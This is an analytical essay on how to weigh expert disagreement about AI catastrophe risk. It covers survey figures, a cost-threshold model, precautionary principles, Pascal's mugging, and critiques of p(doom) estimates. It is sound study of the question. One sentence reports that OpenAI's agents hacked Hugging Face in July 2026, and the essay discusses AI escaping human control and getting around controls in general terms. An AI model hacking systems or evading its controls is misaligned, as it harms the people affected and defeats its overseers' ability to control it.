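# How worried to be about AI catastrophe when expert pessimism may be too high or too low

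## What is being disputed, and what agreement would mean

Researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about whether it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its own future. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put the chance below 0.01%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has put it above 99.9%. There is no record of past cases to check either figure against. Even so, voters, companies and governments have to decide how worried to be and what precautions to pay for.

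### The warnings of September 2026

The argument reached a much wider public on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. In posts that Tom's Hardware quoted in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

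Coxon gave no percentage, but Evan Hubinger did. Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue), wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He also wrote that the risk from present models is low, as Common Dreams noted in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, so his figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

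Critics disputed both the danger and the number. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP, in a report that Gulf News carried, that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific" and that people can still control the situation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Hubinger's 10% is hard to test in this way because it implies that people are far more likely than not to still be here in 2036, so their survival until then would hardly count against it.

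Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, accepted the figure and much of the objection to it. According to the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are compatible if we read the 10% as an expression of how seriously he takes the danger, not as a calculated estimate.

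### What a stated probability refers to

A person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster is usually called their p(doom). The term originated around 2009 on the internet forum LessWrong and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The definition is loose, so a p(doom) means little unless we know which outcome the speaker has in mind, by when, and what they assume about how other people will respond.

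People who warn of AI catastrophe don't all mean the same outcome. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, told Scripps News that he means every person on the planet dying. Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, joined the September warnings about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Even one person's estimate can vary widely with the outcome chosen. In 2023 Christiano put roughly 20% on an AI takeover and roughly 50% on humanity having somehow irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a journalist could fairly have printed either as his p(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects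 predictions and later scores them, has used another threshold, the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

Time frames are just as easy to confuse. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, which is about four years away, and Hubinger wrote about the next ten years. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article applied Hubinger's 10% to "this decade", although the article itself gave the longer period.

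The table lists five figures that circulated in 2026. The first three come from a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The fourth comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The fifth comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds.

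| Who | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | ten years | none given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none given | none given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation and no coordinated slowdown |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | median 10% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | none |
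| 272 experts, Delphi study | over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 | for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | business as usual |

Hubinger and Irving may disagree less than their figures suggest. If the yearly risk stayed constant at the level that gives 10% in a decade, the total would reach 50% after about 66 years. Few people expect the risk to stay constant, since most accounts tie it to the arrival of systems more capable than any today, but the calculation shows how much apparent disagreement a missing deadline can create. The Delphi figure is similar to Hubinger's but suggests more agreement than there is, because it concerns a loss of $100 billion, which would mean a bad year for the world economy but not the end of civilization.

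The conditions behind an estimate are the hardest part to recover, because speakers often leave them out. Williams assumed that governments and companies would do nothing. Someone who expects them to step in could share his view of the technology entirely and still give a much lower number. The number can also depend on whether the speaker takes other people's opinions into account. In 2024, Hinton gave over 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of others.

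### How far apart researchers are

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The general question asks for the probability that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. In December 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier.

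The spread of answers is more telling than the median, which doesn't show how much researchers disagree. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, meaning that a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Some answers ran up to 100%. Portfolio reports consistent counts. Among 1,489 people who answered one of three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The high answers pull the mean well above the median, so a headline about "the average researcher" can give a figure nearly twice as high as a headline about the typical researcher.

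It is less clear how well the respondents represent the whole field. The survey's organisers think that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used for the sample. The answers also predate nearly two years of rapid progress and the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nine in ten people did not reply, and worried people may have been more willing to respond, although a check in the 2023 round found that most groups had replied at similar rates. Self-selection can outweigh every other factor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median audience member at a Harvard event, answering a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, chose the 40% to 60% band.

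Another criticism is that surveys asking for predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in scientific research, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* If a hundred researchers each wavered between 1% and 30% but had to give one number, and all typed 10, the result would look like a firm consensus even though none of them was confident in that figure. When people can answer freely, some decline to give a single number. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, gave his p(doom) in 2023 as 10–90%. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the period to 2050. Omni reported, in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a further group held that too little is known for any estimate.

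Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the AI Impacts survey, defended it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings had led people to underrate how robust its method is. Even a flawless method would not meet the objection from O'Donovan and colleagues, which is about the form of the answer. The quartiles are good evidence that researchers differ from one another but no evidence of how sure any one researcher is.

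### Probability, attention and action

People who argue about AI risk can agree about its probability, how much attention it deserves, or what to do about it. They can agree on one of these and still disagree on the others, and much confusion in the public debate comes from treating them as the same question.

There is no agreement on the probability of catastrophe. How much attention it deserves is a separate question, because other dangers compete for that attention. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers which one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. A further 4% named alignment and control, a related worry, so the 3% somewhat understates concern about systems that escape human direction. In an AI Impacts survey fielded within half a year of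 this one, half the respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or disempowerment. The samples differ, but the results need not conflict. A researcher can believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending human control and still name the deepfakes already in circulation when asked for a single worry.

People can also agree that AI risk deserves attention without agreeing on how likely it is or what to do about it. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of the top US AI laboratories, signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability and proposed no measures, so the laboratory heads could sign it and keep building AI.

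People who agree on little else sometimes agree on what to do. Abbass, who rejects the percentages and thinks the situation is manageable, told AFP in the same interview that governments should not do nothing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who considers extinction a live possibility, wants a licensing system like those for aviation and medicine, Gulf News reported. Both want regulation, though for different reasons and perhaps in different amounts.

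The AI Impacts survey has the same pattern on a larger scale. According to Portfolio, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If half the researchers put p(doom) at 10% or more and only a third want to slow down, presumably a fair number with a double-digit p(doom) would not slow down. Support again falls as the measures become more severe. In a small Cybernews survey, described in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% of 103 researchers wanted to slow the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Americans in a CBS News poll (*Will AI harm humans?*) similarly favoured slowing AI over stopping it.

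### The action threshold

A small piece of arithmetic explains why people with very different probabilities can agree on cheap measures and part over expensive ones. Suppose that a disaster would bring a loss L, in any unit, and that a person puts its probability at p if nobody takes a certain precaution. The precaution costs C, and it removes a share r of the risk, so that the probability falls from p to (1 − r)p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected total is C + (1 − r)pL. The precaution is worth taking when the second sum is smaller than the first, which is to say when C is less than rpL, or

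p > C/(rL).

The quantity on the right is the action threshold: the lowest probability of disaster at which the precaution is worth its cost.

Suppose the loss is 1,000 units and the precaution removes a tenth of the risk, so rL is 100. If the precaution costs 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/100, or 0.5%. Someone who puts p at 1% expects to save 1 unit and someone who puts it at 10% expects to save 10, so both accept without having to settle who is right about p. If the precaution costs 5, the threshold rises to 5%. The person at 10% still expects a net gain of 5, but the person at 1% refuses because they would pay 5 to save an expected 1. If it costs more than 10, both refuse.

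With these values, each percentage point of p justifies one unit of cost. A measure that costs less than 1 is therefore justified on the estimates of about three quarters of the AI Impacts respondents, and one that costs 25 on those of about a quarter at most. A reader commenting on Hanania's article wrote that chances of 2% and 17% call for very similar policies. That is true for measures that cost less than 2, but only the 17% chance justifies those that cost between 2 and 17.

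Agreeing on p would not settle policy, because differences over r can matter as much as differences over p. A person at 10% who thinks the measure removes only a hundredth of the risk will pay at most 1 unit for it, the same as a person at 1% who thinks it removes a tenth. Someone at 95% who believes only a complete halt would help may reject a modest safety rule that a mild optimist supports.

The model rests on assumptions that people in this dispute contest. It measures the end of humanity and the burden of a regulation on the same scale, and it treats the loss from extinction as finite. If L were unlimited, any positive probability would exceed the threshold, however large C was. The model also weighs losses only by their expected size, giving no extra weight to irreversible ones. C has to include the benefits of AI that a precaution delays or prevents, such as new medicines, and estimates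 of those benefits vary as widely as estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Finally, the model assumes that the precaution reduces the risk. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, it argued that pausing alone would hand the industry to less careful rivals. If that is right, r is negative for a one-company pause, and no value of p justifies it.

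In the formula, p is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution. Published figures often measure something different. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasts must already allow for governments banning or curbing the technology. Such a forecast can't show that curbs are unnecessary, because it already factors in the chance that governments will impose them.

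Finally, the model assumes that somebody chooses once, using what they know now. Only their average estimate matters for such a choice. Someone sure that the right figure is 10% and someone who thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely to be correct should both pay 5 units for the measure above, and both expect to gain 5. Suppose they could first find out the right figure, with no risk from the delay. The second person would buy the measure if the figure were 19%, gaining 14, and decline it if the figure were 1%, for an average gain of 7. The information is therefore worth 2 units to the second person and nothing to the first, who was already sure, yet both would answer 10% in a survey that asked for a single number.

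## The view that a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough to act

A precaution that takes little money or effort can be worth taking even when the chance of catastrophe is well below 1%, so people can favour acting on AI risk without thinking that catastrophe is likely. Some go further and hold that a small chance is enough to justify action. They say that once a danger on this scale is credible, governments and companies should start protecting people against it without waiting to settle whether the chance is 2% or 20%.

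### Chappell's argument

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, put this position into a few lines. He posted them in January 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who look for the most effective ways of doing good. The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of mental work, and it has four premises:

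1. Humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing rules it out in principle, and we shouldn't assume that politics or society will block it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive its arrival for long.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humanity could credibly lose control of its future little by little.
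4. We should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment. Such a risk calls for urgent research and for spending on precautions. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count as credible.

Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, but leaves open which measures. He is arguing against people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all. He says they either are confident that the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a risk that isn't negligible, and he finds both positions unreasonable.

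The 1% is the chance of building the technology, not of dying from it, and Chappell gives no figure for the chance of dying. Someone could put humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence at 90% and still say they weren't confident of survival. For that person, the chance of catastrophe within the period would be 1% of 10%, or 0.1%.

Much of the disagreement on the forum was about the first premise. One commenter, an AI researcher, thought the chance of superintelligence in any given decade was far below 1% unless there was strong evidence that it was higher. The commenter didn't count progress in language models as such evidence, because the models can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. The commenter also recalled Ada Lovelace's 1843 warning against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do, which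 came a century before the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Chappell replied that people in Lovelace's day should have thought rapid progress more likely in their own decade than in an arbitrary one. They could have believed this and still been 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle. He also said he would find it incredible if the present period were missing from a list, made at the end of history, of the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence.

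I think that is a good defence of 1%, mainly because 1% is so low. To reject the premise, a person has to be more than 99% sure about the near future of a fast-moving technology, and even well-founded doubts about language models rarely justify that much certainty. The reply would be a much weaker defence of 20%.

### Disagreement as a reason for worry

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that disagreement among experts is a reason to act rather than wait for the experts to settle it. They make this case in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a mature technical field, they say, experts don't disagree this deeply about how a machine works. They reckon that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear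 war risked global catastrophe. Of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger.

Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. When physicists still disputed the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near an atomic bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding it in detail. They argue that AI is different because companies grow their systems without understanding how they work inside. They ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs in the same way. Few people would be reassured if two-thirds of the most decorated scientists warned that the radiation may kill civilians far away and the remaining third called the idea ridiculous.

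This does remove one reason for calm. Justifying a p(doom) of 0.01% takes a good deal of knowledge about how future systems will behave, and so does justifying a very high figure. A field in this state can't supply that knowledge. Soares and Yudkowsky think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they concede that disagreement among experts doesn't establish this, and they refer readers to the arguments instead.

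The cases they compare are also less alike than they seem. The comparison with growing bombs works only if a more capable AI resembles a larger explosive, which LeCun denies. The Manhattan Project scientists would have been agreeing about a war fought with weapons that worked as intended, which is much easier to agree on than whether a machine will escape its makers' control.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

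Chappell's fourth premise belongs to a family of rules called the precautionary principle, under which lack of proof of a serious danger is no reason to delay protecting against it. Emergency room doctors reason the same way when they treat chest pain as a possible heart attack until tests show otherwise. They accept many false positives because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test.

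The weak version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Governments adopted a well-known form of it at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, where they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone objects to this, partly because a government can accept it and still reject any particular measure as too expensive.

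The strong version treats uncertainty itself as a reason to act. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote its best-known statement, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, at the 1998 Wingspread conference. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. For AI, this would mean that a company had to show its next model was safe before training it, and that critics would not have to show it was dangerous.

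In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited rule, built on maximin. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. It would be absurdly cautious as a general rule, since crossing any road might end in death. Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet three conditions taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable information about the probabilities, or have good reason to discount what they have. They must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. And the other options must have possible outcomes that they can't accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes compared must be realistic.

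AI arguably meets the conditions about missing probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. People will disagree about whether it meets the condition about gains, because someone who expects AI to cure cancer and end poverty cares a great deal about the gains that would be lost by being cautious.

Maximin also gives no weight to lowering a risk without eliminating it. Suppose a measure costs 5 units and cuts the risk of a 1,000-unit loss by a tenth. The measure raises the worst possible loss from 1,000 units to 1,005, because the catastrophe may still happen after the money is spent. Maximin therefore rejects it, however likely the catastrophe is. The rule favours only precautions that rule the catastrophe out, which safety research can't guarantee and perhaps only a permanent worldwide ban could.

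*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, denies that any single formula captures precaution and instead describes a handful of precautionary practices from navigation. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a 2006 result by Martin Peterson, who made the precautionary principle precise in several ways and found each version inconsistent with other principles of rational choice. Both criticisms concern precaution as a general theory of decision, which a government doesn't need in order to guard against one danger.

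The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies his version only to possible catastrophes, where he argues it is sensible to guard against the worst that might happen (*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, 2006). He gives three grounds. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a true catastrophe is, even at a low probability. Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution's costs come now and its benefits much later. And risk, where we can put probabilities on the outcomes, differs from uncertainty, where we can't. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) adds a companion principle, under which regulators who face irreversible harm pay to keep open the possibility of preventing it later.

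Sunstein's version is the closest of these to Chappell's premise. It applies only to catastrophes, and it corrects ordinary cost-benefit reasoning rather than replacing it, since two of its grounds are about mistakes people make in that reasoning.

### Precautions that carry risks of their own

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of the strong version. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the principle "literally paralyzing" and objects that it gives no guidance, rather than bad guidance. Both regulating and not regulating create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both, along with everything in between.

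Suppose a government blocks a powerful new AI model because nobody has shown it to be safe. The government has not shown that blocking it is safe either. People may die of diseases that the model would have helped to cure, or a less careful developer abroad may build a similar model first. If whoever proposes a course of action has to prove it safe, the government has to prove that blocking the model is safe.

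Limiting the principle to catastrophes helps a good deal, because a rule that applies only to losses humanity could not recover from can recommend a delay without contradicting itself. A ten-year delay in medical progress would be terrible for the people who died in those years, but humanity would recover from it, and it would not recover from extinction. Sunstein himself grants in *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster, and compares this to government spending against terrorism.

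The limit doesn't remove the difficulty, because halting AI could also lead to catastrophe. The world might then lack the tools to stop an engineered pandemic, for instance. Most writers on precaution accept only threats that are realistic possibilities, which excludes the most fanciful stories on both sides but not an engineered pandemic. Once both options carry a realistic risk of catastrophe, we have to ask which risk is larger, and the precautionary principle was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

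Chappell's argument is less open to objection than the strong version because it uses a 1% risk to justify research and precautionary spending, not a ban. Sunstein has observed that banning anything with a 1% chance of significant harm would bring life to a stop. A government can't both halt AI and press ahead with it, but it can study the dangers of each.

### Pascal's mugging

Another worry is that the same reasoning would justify acting on absurd claims. If a small chance of an enormous loss is reason enough to act, a much smaller chance of a much greater loss should be an even better reason. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a version Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more than it is worth. Pascal doesn't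 believe him, so the mugger raises his offer. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the man will pay, an offer of ten quadrillion times the wallet's value gives him an expected return of ten times what he hands over. The mugger can name any number, so anyone who multiplies probabilities by stakes and always follows the result will hand over their wallet.

A commenter under Chappell's post said that far more professors and scientists believe in Hinduism than in the near arrival of human-level AI, and that the stakes would also be very large if Hinduism were correct. The commenter asked whether everyone should therefore act on it. Another replied that supernatural claims conflict fairly directly with known physics, while human-level AI doesn't. Large companies are also trying to build such AI, and investors are funding them.

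Chappell has said elsewhere that he is inclined to treat astronomical stakes in cases like the mugger's as a sign that the probability is proportionately negligible. On this view, the larger the mugger's offer, the less likely he is to honour it, so raising the offer gains him nothing. Chappell finds the stakes in preventing extinction much more credible.

The two cases should be treated differently because the mugger picks his number to get the result he wants, which is evidence that he is lying. The figure for an extinction, about eight billion deaths, is simply the world's population, and its size doesn't make AI any less likely to kill everyone. The discount becomes more relevant when someone adds trillions of possible future people to the total, since their number is far more speculative. But the case for precaution doesn't depend on them, because a 0.1% chance of losing everyone now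 alive comes to eight million expected deaths.

A 0.1% or 1% chance of catastrophe is much larger than the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's mugging absurd. Engineers and regulators routinely spend money to prevent disasters that are much less likely. Soares and Yudkowsky don't rely on small probabilities, since they think catastrophe is the expected result of building superintelligence.

Even if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, any one project may have only a tiny chance of preventing it. A research grant with one chance in a billion of preventing extinction would save eight lives in expectation, which sounds like excellent value for a million dollars. But nobody can tell one chance in a billion from one in a trillion, and at one in a trillion the same grant would save less than a hundredth of a life. People who want to fund such projects should be able to explain how the work would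 reduce the danger, because the number of lives at stake can make almost any project look worthwhile.

### A threshold that nobody can place

A rule that tells people to act above a certain probability helps only if they can tell whether a case is above it. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) argues that they can't do this for AI consciousness. Treating an AI system that can suffer as a mere machine may cause suffering on an industrial scale, while protecting one that can't suffer wastes resources that could have helped people or animals. The precautionary answer is to protect any system whose chance of being sentient is above some threshold. But theories of consciousness differ on what counts as a sign of it and whether the usual signs mean anything in a machine. Every estimate therefore has a wide margin of error, and McClelland concludes that we can't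 confidently tell whether a system is above the threshold.

He finds the same flaw in a simpler rule against building any system whose consciousness is uncertain. Some people say they can confidently rule out consciousness in present language models, and others say nobody can. They disagree about which cases are uncertain, so the rule doesn't settle their dispute.

The same problem came up in the discussion under Chappell's post. Chappell thought that reasonable uncertainty required assigning at least a 1% chance to superintelligence within five years. One commenter guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million, and knew of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggested otherwise. The two figures measure different things, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap. Telling both people to respect uncertainty won't help, because they disagree about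 how uncertain to be.

The objection is much stronger against expensive precautions than against cheap ones. The middle half of answers in the AI Impacts survey runs from 1% to 25%. If a precaution is worth taking at a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, we don't need to know where in that range the truth lies. If it is worth taking only at 5% or above, we do, and McClelland's problem applies in full.

People can also use a rule made for ranges of probabilities, such as Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), which Stewart mentions. A person following it works out the expected result of each option at every probability they consider reasonable, then takes the option whose worst expected result is best. Suppose the range is 1% to 10%, and the choice is whether to take the earlier measure, which costs 5 units and removes a tenth of the risk of a 1,000-unit loss. The highest expected loss is 100 units without the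 measure and 95 with it (5 in cost and 90 in remaining risk). The rule therefore favors the measure, although at 1% it would cost more than it saves. Unlike plain maximin, Γ-maximin counts reducing a risk as a benefit. Its weakness is that the decision depends on the top of the range, so persuading others to include 50% as a reasonable probability more or less decides the policy.

McClelland proposes asking instead whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. An AI can suffer only if it has such states, and he thinks researchers can investigate whether it does without solving the problem of consciousness. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can answer no without knowing whether they are conscious.

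A similar test may work for catastrophe. A system that can't pursue a goal for long without human help, or can't get around the controls on it, is unlikely to take over the world, and evaluators can test for both abilities. As with the sharks, the test is most useful when the answer is no, because a system that has the abilities may or may not be likely to use them against us. But while McClelland's test rules out suffering whatever the truth about consciousness, testing for a few abilities wouldn't rule out other kinds of disaster, such as people using a fairly limited system to make a weapon.

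### What a small chance justifies

One can consistently hold that a small chance of catastrophe justifies some actions but not others. Emergency room doctors test nearly everyone who comes in with chest pain, because a test is cheap and a missed heart attack can be fatal. They don't operate on all of these patients, because the same small chance of a heart attack doesn't justify surgery.

Research and monitoring correspond to the tests in this comparison, and rough figures show how small a risk can justify them. If we count only the eight billion people now alive and value each life at $1 million, far below what American regulators use, a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of $8 trillion. A programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth up to $80 billion. With the sceptical commenter's figure of one in ten million, the same programme would be worth up to $8 million.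 That commenter supported some investigation and some precautions, and objected only to calling more of them urgent.

The AI researcher who disputed Chappell's first premise also argued that such a programme would remove no risk, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist and most safety research has no measurable effect on the danger. If that is right, the programme is worth nothing, however likely catastrophe is. This is a serious objection to particular research projects but is less convincing against monitoring, since people who aren't sure whether a dangerous technology is coming have an obvious reason to find out. The researcher also thought that AI safety already gets plenty of money. Chappell's argument doesn't refute this, because it shows that society should spend something on the problem without showing that it should spend more.

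A halt is expensive enough that the size of the chance matters. Suppose that stopping the most advanced AI work for five years costs the world $6 trillion, or roughly 1% of its output in each of those years. With the same value on each life, a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should accept the halt if it removes more than 7.5% of the risk. At 0.1%, it would have to remove more than 75%, and at one in ten million, even removing all of the risk wouldn't justify the halt. Postponing the danger by five years doesn't remove it, so a supporter of the halt has to say what people would do with the time. The cost is also disputed, and $6 trillion may be much too low if AI is about to transform medicine and the economy.

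So a 1% chance can justify even a halt, but only for someone who also has a fairly definite view of the halt's benefits and drawbacks. The precautionary approach McClelland describes calls only for measures with relatively small drawbacks, which are much less drastic than a halt. Soares and Yudkowsky want to stop the race to superintelligence because they believe it will probably end in disaster. Someone who accepts only Chappell's four premises has reason to fund the research and the monitoring, but would need to be surer of the numbers before supporting a halt.

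## The view that the probabilities are too weak to guide policy

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are reliable enough to justify a halt or any other burdensome restriction on AI. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They republished it in autumn 2026, when p(doom) was in the headlines, and wrote in a new preface that the estimates were no more rigorous than they had been two years earlier.

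Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using p(doom) to decide policy, not to forecasting in general. Narayanan, for example, advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks for predictions about AI. The two write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence, and that an estimate of extinction by AI deserves the same treatment. A forecaster could try to justify such an estimate with past frequencies, a tested model or a good track record, but they argue that none of these is available.

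### Past frequencies and tested models

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so someone forecasting a Greek exit could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

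Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much further from any precedent. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The method works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need, usually by assuming it needs about as many computations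 as a human brain. Even if they are right, we still don't know whether people could control such an AI.

This part of the argument is hard to fault, and Hinton concedes most of it when he says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. But people can have evidence without a frequency or a model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insight, but they deny that anyone's judgement can turn it into a number that a government should rely on.

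### What a forecaster's record can show

The most careful attempt Narayanan and Kapoor know of to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, gave a median of 0.38%, and three quarters answered 1% or less. Participants had to explain their answers, but Narayanan and Kapoor found the explanations no better than ordinary speculation. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

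If Narayanan and Kapoor had to choose, they would lean toward the superforecasters' figure because of the superforecasters' record. But they don't think skill at one kind of question carries over to a very different kind. We wouldn't believe a good election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens were about to land.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Forecasters can be compared by their Brier scores, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens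 and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster get the better score.

If ε is the lowest permitted forecast (here 0.01) and p is the true probability, the second forecaster's expected score is worse by (ε − p)² whenever p is below ε. This difference averages ε²/3 over those questions, which make up a share ε of the total, so the overall difference is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. Chance variation in the scores is far larger, and the number of forecasts needed to overcome it grows as 1/ε⁶.

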